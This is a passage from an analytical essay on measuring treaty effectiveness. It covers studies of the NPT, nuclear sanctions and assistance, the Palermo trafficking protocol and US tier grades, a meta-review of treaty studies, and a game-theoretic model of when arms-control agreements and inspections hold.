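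The studies also differed in whether they looked at states starting a weapons programme or finishing a weapon, and a treaty could affect one without affecting the other. Jo and Gartzke found in 2007 that states which had signed the NPT were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation worldwide. A selection effect would produce this pattern, because it would make members look restrained without reducing the number of programmes. The pattern could also arise if the treaty prevented some programmes while something else, such as the spread of nuclear technology, led to others.

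### Is the effect measurable at all?

Bressler doubts that better data would settle the matter, and suggests that the NPT's effect may be what the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a "fundamentally unidentified" question, one that no available comparison can answer. The ideal experiment would be to run history twice, with and without the treaty, and count the nuclear states each time. The next best would be to assign membership at random. Neither is possible, and governments joined for reasons closely connected to their nuclear plans.

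The NPT's effect is hard to measure because its members include very different governments. One never wanted the bomb and joined for the nuclear technology and the good reputation. Another planned to build one, joined reluctantly under pressure from its allies, and then found that inspections made the plan too risky. In a third country, leaders joined sincerely, but their successors wanted a bomb and feared that expelling the inspectors would invite sanctions or an attack. The treaty constrained the second and third governments and made no difference to the first, but all three would say publicly that they had never wanted nuclear weapons.

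Near-universal membership adds to the problem. By 2000 only Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan remained outside the treaty, and three of those four had nuclear weapons. Comparisons of members with similar non-members therefore have to rely mostly on data from the 1970s and 1980s, and data since 2000 add very little.

The treaty may also have changed what non-members did. A country that refused to join still faced the treaty's export rules, which made it harder to buy what it needed for a bomb. A non-member might have felt safer because its neighbours had joined. If the NPT restrained both members and non-members, comparing the two groups would understate its effect.

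The most obvious reply to Bressler's argument is to compare each state with itself before and after it joined the treaty. This controls for anything about the state that stays constant, such as its geography, but not for changes of mind. Sweden, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all joined after deciding against nuclear weapons, so the comparison would credit the treaty with decisions they had already made.

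Another reply is that the screening theory is incomplete, because some governments that wanted the bomb, such as those of Iraq, Libya and North Korea, did join. But their interest is known because they pursued the bomb while they were members, which makes them poor evidence that the treaty restrains states. Members that gave up the idea for fear of inspectors would be much better evidence, but they probably left little trace.

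Bressler accepts that a clever research design might still help. One approach is to find an "instrument", something that pushed certain states into a treaty without otherwise affecting their behaviour. A good instrument for the NPT is hard to imagine. American pressure, for example, pushed states to join, but it also directly discouraged them from building weapons. However, Bressler also writes that if the hidden differences between members and non-members are limited, Fuhrmann and Lupu's results are strong evidence of a large effect.

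A treaty that only screened states would still have some use, since other governments could focus on the few that stayed out. They would have had good reason to watch India, Israel and Pakistan.

### The threat of American sanctions

Selection can also make a successful policy look like a failure. The political scientist Nicholas Miller found that US sanctions stopped a nuclear weapons programme already under way in only 3 of 22 cases. But the governments most afraid of sanctions would never have started a programme, so they do not appear among the 22.

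Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tested this idea on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that required penalties for countries taking certain steps towards a bomb, which made the threat of American sanctions more believable. If the threat worked, countries that relied heavily on the United States should have become less likely to pursue nuclear weapons afterwards. Miller measured reliance by trade, aid and the presence of American troops, and found the expected pattern. After the laws passed, the countries that pursued nuclear weapons were mostly ones with little to lose from American sanctions.

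The theory also explains two of the rare successes, South Korea and Taiwan, which began their programmes before the new laws, when they had less reason to expect punishment. In a doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) argues that the threat of sanctions largely explains the worldwide decline in the pursuit of nuclear weapons.

Sanctions are a rival explanation for some of what people credit to the NPT. Most of the reviewers in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), which discusses Miller's later book on the subject, find the case for sanctions convincing. One of them, Fuhrmann, notes that Miller's result holds when the statistical model includes NPT membership, but suspects that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 may pick up some of the treaty's influence.

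The data can't separate the causes cleanly because too much happened at about the same time. West Germany and Italy ratified the NPT in 1975 and Japan in 1976, and all three relied on American protection. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also began meeting in 1975, as Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, points out. Andrew Coe adds that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which was also working to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

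Sanctions and the treaty may also have depended on each other. Fuhrmann suggests that the NPT made it easier to justify punishing a country, particularly when many governments had to agree. If so, a model that treats the effects of sanctions and membership as separate will give wrong estimates of both, because the treaty worked partly by making the American threat of sanctions more credible.

Coe also disputes Miller's finding that rewards work less well than sanctions. In Coe's view, American offers failed to sway France and Pakistan because both expected to get the benefits whether or not they stopped. A reward, like a threat, has to be conditional to change behaviour. Similarly, a government that expects to remain under sanctions whatever it does has less reason to give up its nuclear programme. Miller (2019) urged the United States to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful once a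 country strikes a bargain, and to consider lifting some sanctions unrelated to the nuclear programme.

### Help with nuclear technology

The NPT promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. If that technology makes it easier to build a bomb, this access could encourage proliferation even as the rest of the treaty discourages it, and comparing members with non-members would show only the net effect.

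The largest published effect concerns help closely related to weapons work. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) compiles every known case from 1945 to 2000 in which a state received a weapon design, a significant amount of bomb-grade material, or help with building a plant to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Twelve states received such help, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had acquired nuclear weapons by 2000, as had six states that Kroenig counts as unassisted.

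Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how conditions change the chance that an event will happen at a given time if it has not already happened. The data covered 156 countries and 5,901 country-years. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade, Kroenig found that help raised the risk of acquiring the bomb by 711 percent, to about eight times the risk without help. The ranges in the last column are derived from Kroenig's standard errors.

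| States compared | Risk with help, relative to no help | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| All states | 8.1 times | 2.3 to 28 times |
| Only states with a weapons programme | 4.4 times | 1.1 to 17 times |

The true effect could therefore be modest or enormous, even if the model is right in every other respect. Kroenig also matched assisted states with similar unassisted ones and got an even higher estimate, an increase of more than 1,200 percent. The results held when Kroenig removed China, Israel and Pakistan from the data one at a time.

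Selection is a problem here too, because states that want a bomb are more likely to ask for a plutonium plant, and none of Kroenig's matching variables directly measures whether a state wants one. Restricting the analysis to states that already had a weapons programme removes part of this problem and reduces the estimate by almost half. Pakistan is also the only assisted state in the data that acquired the bomb after the NPT opened for signature, since China and Israel already had nuclear weapons by then.

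Industrial capacity mattered more than foreign help in Kroenig's model. For states above a certain level of industry, the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons was about 31 times that of states below it. Openness to trade made no clear difference, which counts somewhat against Solingen's argument that governments seeking trade and foreign investment avoid the bomb. But Kroenig studied which states acquired weapons, and Solingen's argument is mainly about which ones wanted them.

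Evidence about ordinary civilian help is more divided. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and concluded that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a security threat. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which supports work ranging from cancer treatment to uranium mining. They found that states receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. The same agency is responsible for detecting such efforts.

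Miller, by contrast, concluded that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to proliferation. *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017), a summary of Miller's research, reports that more than 15 countries have pursued nuclear weapons since the first power reactor started up in the 1950s. Only five of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) already had an energy programme when they began. Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that this is because power plants attract monitoring and leave a country more exposed to sanctions.

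These findings conflict less than they appear to. Fuhrmann counted agreements, many of which covered research reactors or training for countries that never built a power station, whereas Miller looked at energy programmes. Help with a research reactor can teach scientists useful skills without making a country's electricity supply depend on foreign fuel. Hymans (2011) doubts even the technical benefit, arguing from the history of Yugoslavia under Tito that foreign civilian help can seriously hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. One case cannot overturn a statistical pattern, but it does show that a country can receive help without becoming more capable.

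The kind of nuclear technology a country receives probably affects the risk of proliferation more than the amount of help it gets. Power reactors under inspection appear to carry little risk, while enrichment and plutonium plants appear to carry a good deal. The NPT promises peaceful technology without clearly distinguishing between these two groups, so suppliers later made that distinction through export controls.

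### How large the effect could be

Joining the NPT probably made states somewhat less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The best-designed study supports this conclusion, and earlier studies either agree or are inconclusive. Inspections and the threat of sanctions could plausibly explain the effect. This evidence is not proof, because hidden differences in what governments wanted could have produced the same statistics.

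The size of the effect is much less certain. It could be far smaller than Fuhrmann and Lupu's 83 percent if the states that joined were already less interested in the bomb, and an effect close to zero is consistent with the data. The effect could also be larger, because the estimate leaves out any restraint the treaty imposed on non-members. Nobody has a sound way to measure either error, so 83 percent is not the middle of a known range.

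Estimating how many more nuclear-armed states there would be without the treaty is harder still. Many countries that start a weapons programme never finish it, so preventing ten programmes might prevent only a few arsenals. The yearly rates also come from states with similar measured characteristics, and applying them to all 190 or so countries would include many that had neither the means nor any reason to build a bomb.

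Even a dramatic new case might not do much to show whether the NPT restrains its members. A government that has already decided to build a bomb has good reason to leave the treaty first. So if Iran left, as some of its legislators want, and then built a bomb, its departure could be a result of that decision. Many people would still take it as proof that membership had been holding Iran back.

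## Statistical studies of anti-trafficking law and of treaties in general

Researchers who study the NPT have at most a few dozen weapons programmes to compare. Anti-trafficking law offers far more cases, because most of the world's governments changed their laws within about fifteen years. UNODC counted 33 countries that had laws against most forms of trafficking when the Palermo Protocol took effect in 2003, and 158 by August 2016. With so many changes, researchers can study why governments pass such laws, but finding out whether the laws reduced trafficking is much harder.

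### Complying where it is cheapest

Cho and Vadlamannati (2012), in *Compliance with the Anti-trafficking Protocol*, predicted that governments would put unequal effort into the Protocol's three duties: prosecution, protection and prevention. Full compliance is expensive, so a government that wants to satisfy powerful countries will choose the duties that do this most easily. They expected governments to favor prevention, which matters most to those countries and meets the least resistance at home. A poster campaign or a course for border guards is cheap and meets little opposition. Shelters and residence permits for foreign victims cost more, and prosecutions can expose officials who take bribes.

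They tested the prediction on 147 countries from 2001 to 2009, using an index that Cho had developed with Axel Dreher and Eric Neumayer. The index gives each government a yearly score from 1 to 5 for each of the three duties, where 5 means full compliance. Ratifying the Protocol had its strongest effect on prevention. Its effect on prosecution was weaker, and there was little sign that it improved protection.

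Studies of the Protocol face the same selection effect as studies of the NPT, and Cho and Vadlamannati tried to correct for it statistically. It also helped that many countries joined during the years they studied, so the data cover policies both before and after ratification. But a new government determined to fight trafficking might have ratified the Protocol and improved its policies at the same time, and Cho and Vadlamannati would then have wrongly attributed the improvement to the Protocol.

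Selection less easily explains why the results differed so much across the three duties. A government that was simply keen to stop trafficking would presumably have worked on all of them. The differences also don't match the Protocol's wording, which is firmest on prosecution, where the effect was weaker.

Another possible explanation is that prosecution scores were rising everywhere, since many countries that had not ratified the Protocol were also passing criminal laws in these years. Ratification would then seem to make little difference to the scores, even if the Protocol had started the trend by giving governments a definition to copy. The index also relies largely on the US State Department's annual trafficking report, so its scores depend partly on what American officials noticed, and they could notice a publicity campaign more easily than a badly run shelter.

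### Why neighbours passed similar laws

Cho, Dreher and Neumayer (2014) used the same index to test whether a country's policies depended on those of other countries. Prosecution and prevention policies spread between neighbours and between major trading partners, but protection policies did not. All three spread among countries with similar politics or culture. To their surprise, they found no sign that the main destination countries had pressured victims' home countries into tightening their policies. This does not fit well with the idea that governments were trying to please powerful countries.

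In *The Global Diffusion of Law*, Beth Simmons, Paulette Lloyd and Brandon Stewart (2018) propose a different motive for making trafficking a crime. If one country cracks down, traffickers may move their business to a neighbouring country, which then has a reason to pass its own law, whatever it thinks of the victims. Simmons and her colleagues expected countries to fear this most where traffickers could move most easily, so they looked at road connections between countries. They found that the laws spread along road networks.

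Roads are a useful measure because governments mostly built them for reasons unrelated to trafficking. Still, countries with good roads between them often share a legal tradition, a regional organisation and the same foreign advisers, and any of these could lead them to pass similar laws at about the same time. The fear of diversion does explain why protection policies failed to spread between neighbours in the earlier study, since a shelter in one country does not drive traffickers into the next.

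Simmons and her colleagues also argue that the laws spread because governments saw trafficking more as organised crime than as an abuse of human rights. A government worried about its borders could support a crime treaty without much sympathy for migrants. Limits on AI may not spread in the same way, because few governments want to attract traffickers, but some might welcome AI companies that a neighbouring country had driven out.

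### Grading other governments

In October 2000, two months before governments first signed the Protocol, the US Congress passed the Trafficking Victims Protection Act, which requires the State Department to report every year on how well other governments are fighting trafficking. The report now covers about 185 countries, according to the CIA. It grades them by standards set in American law (US State Department, *Request for Information for the 2026 Trafficking in Persons Report*, 2026), so a country can comply with the Protocol and still get a poor grade.

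| Grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The government meets the minimum standards |
| Tier 2 | It falls short but is making significant efforts |
| Tier 2 Watch List | As Tier 2, but it has many victims, or more than before, without an adequate response, or cannot show that its efforts are increasing |
| Tier 3 | It falls short and is not making significant efforts |

A country can stay on the Watch List for only a limited time before it has to move up or down, according to the charity AIM's *The 2025 Trafficking in Persons Report*. Bolivia began its second year on the list in October 2026 and could drop to Tier 3 in the next report, according to The Rio Times' *Bolivia Stays on US Trafficking Watch List on 8 October* (2026).

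Under the statute, which CustomsMobile reprints, a Tier 3 ranking restricts American aid that is neither humanitarian nor related to trade, and can also affect funding for educational and cultural exchanges. Presidents can waive the restrictions and often have.

Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons (2015) found in *Politics by Number* that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the State Department included them in the report, and also when it put them on the Watch List. The Watch List carries no penalty of its own, so the threat to aid is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though some governments may have feared falling into Tier 3. Kelley and Simmons think the grades work largely by embarrassing governments, because a ranking makes it easy for journalists, opposition parties and other governments to compare countries.

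The State Department did not choose countries at random, however. In the early years it graded only those with a significant number of known victims, and these countries had more reason to pass a law anyway. Finding out about victims also takes effort, so a country may have entered the report just as local campaigners were becoming active.

Kelley's book *Scorecard Diplomacy* (2017) helps with this problem because it examines what happened inside governments. Kelley drew on country studies, interviews, a survey of campaign groups and American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks. In the cables, foreign officials complain about their countries' grades and ask how to improve them. American diplomats gave them lists of steps, and the next year's report recorded whether their governments had taken those steps. Kelley concludes that concern for reputation explains much of the grades' effect,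 and that yearly grading kept up pressure that a single condemnation could not have sustained.

Japan is one of the better examples of a country changing its practice as well as its law. The State Department put it on the Watch List in 2004, and the next year Japan made trafficking a crime. It also tightened the "entertainer" visas that traffickers had used to bring in women for bars and nightclubs. The number of Filipinos entering on these visas fell from about 80,000 in 2004 to fewer than 10,000 in 2006. Not every entertainer was a victim, though, and some traffickers probably switched to other routes.

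Local bodies use the grades too. Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission's *Lebanon in the 2026 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2026) compares the country's last two assessments. Lebanon stayed in Tier 2. Convictions and referrals of victims to services rose, but gaps remained in victim protection.

### Politics in the grades

Critics have long complained that the State Department grades countries more leniently when the United States needs them. The best evidence is a 2015 Reuters investigation, which reported that the department's trafficking experts had disagreed with its regional diplomats about the grades of 17 countries that year and lost 14 of the disputes. Malaysia moved up from Tier 3, although its courts had convicted only three traffickers in 2014, down from nine the year before. Congress had just barred fast-track approval of trade deals with Tier 3 countries, and the United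 States was negotiating a trade deal that included Malaysia. The State Department denied that politics played any part.

The rules leave plenty of room for judgement. In its questionnaire for the 2026 report, the US State Department said that promises of future action do not count towards the minimum standards. But the department may consider some promises, such as a written national plan, when it decides between the Watch List and Tier 3, the only grade that carries penalties. A government can therefore sometimes avoid Tier 3 by writing such a plan.

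Some recent grades are hard to reconcile with the figures. Guyana kept Tier 1 in 2026 even though its trafficking investigations fell from 31 to 16 and the authorities referred only 25 of 390 victims to care, according to The Rio Times' *Guyana Trafficking Probes Halve as US Keeps Tier 1* (2026). The Rio Times' *Cabo Verde Moves Up to Tier 2 on Trafficking* (2026) reports that Cabo Verde moved off the Watch List after one new prosecution and no convictions. Ghana's promotion looks more deserved because its prosecutions more than tripled. It is now the only African country in the top tier (Diarra, 2026, *Ghana Rises to Tier 1 in US Trafficking Report*). These figures don't prove favouritism in any one case, because the standards cover more than prosecutions and small countries' numbers fluctuate.

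Political grades do not necessarily undermine Kelley and Simmons's finding, since even an unfair grade can push a government to pass a law, but they do limit where grading will work. China remained in Tier 3 in 2026 over forced labour and other abuses, according to webindia123's *US State Department report keeps China in Tier 3 over forced labour* (2026). It has been there since 2017. A country that needs little from Washington can tolerate the embarrassment. Miller found that the threat of nuclear sanctions has the same limit.

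### The 2025 and 2026 reports

The report has since lost some of its standing. The 2025 edition came out on 29 September, nearly three months late, after the State Department had laid off most of the staff in the office that prepares it. It moved Brazil and South Africa down to the Watch List while both governments were quarrelling with the Trump administration, as Reuters' *US puts Brazil, South Africa on human trafficking watch list* (2025) pointed out. But PACT's *Inside the 2025 TIP Report* (2025) describes the rankings as broadly in line with earlier years, which suggests that the downgrades were exceptions and that the office kept its usual method.

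The secretary of state broke with custom by not presenting the report in public. ATEST (2025), an American coalition of anti-trafficking groups, complained that the section on the United States left out large cuts to the government's anti-trafficking programmes. The coalition thought the omission had damaged the report's credibility.

The office survived, and in February 2026 it was gathering material for the next Trafficking in Persons Report under an acting director, Rachel Poynter, to whom ATEST (2026) sent comments. In June the president's nominee to lead the office, Barbera Thornhill, testified before the Senate. The US State Department's *Release of the 2026 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2026), dated 8 October, is a single paragraph. The report came out later in the year than the 2025 report had.

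The effect was measured before these changes, when the office had a full staff and diplomats followed up on its recommendations. Nobody yet knows whether a late report from a smaller office has the same effect. The cuts could also harm research, because Cho's index and others like it depend on the information the office collects.

### Promises that nobody reviews

The parties to the Protocol could have produced better evidence themselves, but they took ten years, from 2008 to 2018, to agree on a peer review system for the Protocol and its parent convention. When GI-TOC assessed the convention in October 2024, the system had not completed any country reviews. Governments tightly control what the system publishes, and its reviews cover laws more than effects on crime.

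By then the convention's secretariat had analysed questionnaire answers from only 43 countries, less than a quarter of the parties, and reviewers had not yet checked the answers. Unchecked answers may be unreliable, because countries that report their own compliance are not always compliant, according to research cited in *Palermo at 20*, a retrospective on the Protocol.

The parent convention obliges governments to outlaw taking part in an organised criminal group, among other things. Almost all of Africa's 54 countries had joined it, but a 2018 study cited by GI-TOC found that only 25 had the relevant laws and only 20 had laws matching the convention's definitions. Laws against trafficking spread much further, perhaps partly because the United States grades countries on trafficking every year, while no powerful government does the same for how they define a criminal group. Money laundering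 offers some support for this explanation. Most of the 43 countries had carried out the convention's rules on it, and the intergovernmental Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries that do too little about it.

Safe havens for criminals have multiplied since 2000, but GI-TOC does not conclude that the convention failed. Its researchers called the convention's influence on criminal markets impossible to assess because they could not separate it from everything else that changed. They complain that governments seem content with this uncertainty because governments treat ratification as an achievement in itself.

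### A review of 224 studies

The broadest statistical evidence covers treaties on many subjects. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) tried to find every quantitative study of the effects of a treaty among more than two countries. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies, according to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders. They pooled the results of 82 higher-quality studies that gave enough detail.

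The team described its main comparisons in advance, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so it is less likely to have gone looking for a striking pattern afterwards.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The pooled results for the other five groups (environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime matters and security) showed no significant effect in the intended direction. Poirier and Hoffman summarise the findings for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. They add that two of the largest social benefits in the data, less child labour and easier migration to new member countries, came with a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

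They also compared four features that negotiators can write into a treaty: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement (such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's bodies). Outside trade and finance, only enforcement showed any potential to make treaties more effective.

### How the review combined different outcomes

One study might measure child labour and another sulphur emissions, so nobody can average the raw results. Hoffman's team converted each one to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance):

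Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if Z is above about 2 or below about −2. Converting results to Z puts every study on one scale, but Z measures how strong the evidence is and is a poor guide to how large the effect is. Suppose a treaty cuts child labour by 4 percent, and a study with little data has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Z is then 1, which is not significant. With four times as many independent observations, the standard error would fall to 2 points and Z would rise to 2, even though the treaty's effect was the same.

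Customs offices record trade between thousands of pairs of countries every year, whereas reliable figures on torture or forced labour are scarce. Some of the gap between trade treaties and treaties on other subjects may therefore come from better data. Data quality probably does not explain the whole gap, because a country that breaks a trade treaty can lose access to its customers, which gives its government an immediate reason to comply.

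The paper's title also goes further than the evidence. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", which are very different conclusions. Poirier told Nautilus that the team analysed 53 treaties, so even the full set of 224 studies averages only about four per treaty, compared with the 13 that Fuhrmann and Lupu found on the NPT. The pooled result for security treaties averages across different agreements, so it does not show whether the NPT itself worked. The review had no separate group for crime, so it does not test the Palermo Protocol either.

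Evidence on a treaty's effects can be thin, as it is for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. In Hoffman's review, this treaty was associated with the most harmful effects, including more child labour. Yet *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, published in 2019, describes itself as only the second quantitative study of the effects of adopting it. The first, by Simmons, had found a weak benefit for one kind of vaccination and no clear effect on another. Nearly every country ratified the convention within a few years, so researchers had few non-members for comparison. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have joined for the diplomatic rewards. That could explain why joining did no good, but it explains less well why child labour would rise.

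An average can also hide successes. The review found no significant effect for the group of treaties that includes the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, which Ravishankara, Velders and colleagues (2021) call arguably the most successful global environmental treaty in history. The protocol also restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so it fits the finding on enforcement well.

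### What the result on enforcement can support

Governments decide whether to put penalties in a treaty, which creates a separate selection problem. They may accept penalties mainly when they already expect to comply, which would make enforcement look more useful than it is. They may also insist on penalties when the temptation to cheat is strongest, which would make enforcement look less useful than it is. It is unclear from the review which bias is larger. Strict enforcement may also keep some countries from joining, and a study of members' behaviour would not detect this.

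The poor results for oversight also need careful interpretation. In a human rights treaty, oversight often means a committee that reads reports written by governments, whereas IAEA inspectors weigh plutonium and take dust samples. A result that groups the two together is weak evidence on whether inspection works when the forbidden thing is physical and hard to hide.

Two other findings have more than one explanation. Studies found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that negotiating and signing change officials' attitudes. But a government may sign because it has already decided to change, and then take years to ratify. Treaties also seemed less effective when more countries had negotiated them. Negotiators may have weakened the wording so that every country would agree, or the worldwide treaties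 may have dealt with harder problems.

Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement. This is a reasonable warning to negotiators, but too strong as a general rule. The Palermo Protocol has no penalties, and most governments still made trafficking a crime after it was agreed. Some of the pressure to do so came from outside the treaty, from the United States and from governments' fear of becoming the easiest country in the region for traffickers.

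### From laws to outcomes

For an anti-trafficking law to reduce the number of victims, someone has to enforce it, enforcement has to deter traffickers, and the traffickers must not simply move elsewhere. There is less evidence for each step than for the one before. UNODC's 2014 global report found that about 15 percent of the 128 countries it covered recorded no trafficking convictions between 2010 and 2012. There is no reliable data on how the number of victims has changed over time.

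This helps to reconcile Kelley and Simmons with Hoffman's team. Kelley and Simmons asked whether governments passed a law, which a parliament can do quickly and researchers can easily check. Most of the outcomes Hoffman's team studied, such as child labour or respect for human rights, depend on thousands of officials and millions of private people. Outside pressure could easily change the law without changing these outcomes, particularly if governments choose the easiest way to comply, as Cho and Vadlamannati argue.

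Cambodia has taken most of the formal steps against trafficking. It joined the Protocol in 2007 and passed an anti-trafficking law in 2008, so a count of countries with such laws would include it. Yet scam compounds later held tens of thousands of people there, and in 2025 the State Department kept Cambodia in Tier 3 and, as PACT notes, named it a state sponsor of trafficking.

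## Formal models of when agreements hold

A country that builds nuclear weapons may soon prompt a neighbour to build them too, but one that tolerates traffickers rarely causes its neighbours to do the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why this difference matters. Researchers assume certain costs and benefits and work out which promises governments would keep. This can show that an explanation is consistent, but researchers need historical evidence to tell whether it fits a particular treaty.

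### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose two governments agree not to build a weapon. In each period, say a year, each of them either complies or secretly cheats. Whether complying pays depends on five quantities:

- R is what a government gets per period while both comply.
- T is what it gets in a period when it cheats and the other side has not yet noticed.
- P is what it gets per period after the agreement collapses.
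- q is the chance per period that the other side detects cheating.
- d, between 0 and 1, is how much weight the government gives the next period compared with this one.

A government that cheats for one period gains T − R at once. With probability q the other side finds out and the agreement collapses, which costs the cheat R − P in every later period. Those later losses are worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today, because the weights d, d², d³ and so on add up to d/(1 − d). Complying pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

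q·d(R − P)/(1 − d) ≥ T − R

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives the usual form of the condition:

d·q·(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)·(T − R)

The same condition deters a government that plans to go on cheating until someone catches it. With R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the detection rate it requires rises steeply with the temptation to cheat:

| Payoff from undetected cheating (T) | Chance of detection needed per period |
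|---|---|
| 5 | 11 percent |
| 20 | 94 percent |
| 21 | 100 percent |
| More than 21 | No rate is high enough |

A cheater loses 18 in total when the agreement collapses. If T is above 21, cheating for a single period gains more than 18, so even certain detection does not deter it.

Harsher consequences can make up for weaker detection. If sanctions reduced P from 1 to −1, a temptation of 20 would require a detection rate of 47 percent instead of 94. Impatience raises the detection rate an agreement needs. For a government that expects to lose power soon and has a d of 0.5, even a temptation of 5 requires certain detection.

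The condition assumes that each government acts as a single decision-maker, that the payoffs stay the same over time, and that the other side always responds to cheating it detects. It also assumes that the cheater's advantage ends when the agreement does. That last assumption is unrealistic for nuclear weapons, because a state that secretly finishes a bomb gets to keep it, so T has to include the value of a lasting advantage. Meeting the condition makes compliance possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two governments that each expect the other to cheat may both do so.

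The last assumption is that inspectors never raise false alarms. If they wrongly reported cheating in 5 percent of periods and any such report ended the agreement, a temptation of 5 would require a detection rate of about 21 percent instead of 11, because complying would no longer reliably preserve the agreement. The agreement would also last only twenty periods on average, even if nobody cheated. Governments can reduce this risk by investigating before they respond, but that gives a real cheater more time.

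### Why the condition fits the NPT better than the Palermo Protocol

Most NPT members meet the condition easily. Many have little use for a bomb, so T is barely above R. Those that want one need large plants and years of work, which gives others many chances to notice. If caught, they may face sanctions, lose an ally's protection or see a rival start its own programme, so P is well below R.

The Palermo Protocol involves two separate decisions, one by the trafficker and one by the government. Traffickers are not parties to the treaty and lose nothing if it collapses, so their decision depends on the profit, the chance of arrest and the punishment. Suppose the police have a 1 in 200 chance of catching a trafficker in a given year. To deter someone who cares only about money, the punishment would have to cost more than 200 times the year's profit. The ILO estimates that profit at about $10,000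 per victim, which puts the threshold at $2 million per victim.

A government that neglects its duties under the Protocol risks little retaliation from the other parties. They will not close their own shelters because it failed to open any, so R − P is close to zero. The government therefore complies mainly where compliance is easy or benefits it. This fits Cho and Vadlamannati's finding that ratification improved prevention more than protection, and the evidence that governments passed criminal laws to avoid attracting traffickers from neighboring countries.

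Better reviews of countries' performance would therefore achieve little by themselves. They would raise q, but the condition multiplies q by R − P, which is close to zero, so the product would stay small. The grades the United States gives countries on trafficking work better because they add a penalty from outside the treaty.

### Inspections that expose the inspected country

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments often refuse intrusive inspections, even though these could deter cheating on arms agreements. In its model, one state might secretly arm and another tries to find out whether it has. The first state can stay closed, leaving its rival to rely on spies and satellites, or it can admit inspectors. But inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles also learn about its layout, guards and permitted weapons. The rival could use this knowledge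 in a war or an arms race.

Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose that deterring cheating takes a 60 percent chance of detection. If the inspected state can safely allow inspections with up to a 75 percent chance of detection, any level between 60 and 75 percent will work. If it can safely allow only up to 40 percent, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

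Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. In the simpler game, nothing can deter a government whose T is above 21, because a cheater always gets one full period of advantage. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state with perfect monitoring can respond as quickly as it could have without the agreement, so a cheater gets no head start. That may not hold if complying makes a country slower to respond, since a government that has closed its weapons laboratories or stopped developing advanced AI may need years to rebuild what it gave up.

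"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" tests its theory of why arms control is rare on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

In Iraq, the office that hid weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

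Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this problem Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about the war is doubtful, because the United States invaded even though the IAEA had just reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Coe and Vaynman point out that after the invasion American investigators did settle whether Iraq had revived the programme, but by then the regime had fallen, so inspections could no longer endanger it.

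The interwar evidence is stronger. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow battleship construction. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, and the powers never agreed on any. British officials feared that inspectors would discover how far the country's stocks of war material had run down, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

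In the INF Treaty talks, the United States first demanded inspections of almost any missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections, such as those at Votkinsk, where a sensor could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. By then the Soviet leadership had also decided that its generals wanted secrecy mainly to hide their incompetence.

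That change of mind is a problem for the theory, because Soviet missile factories held much the same secrets as before, but politicians now thought the risk was smaller. Coe and Vaynman infer the risks of inspection largely from what officials said about them, and an official who opposes an agreement for other reasons can always cite the risk of spying. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) makes the related point that adversaries have to be willing to negotiate before verification becomes the main obstacle.

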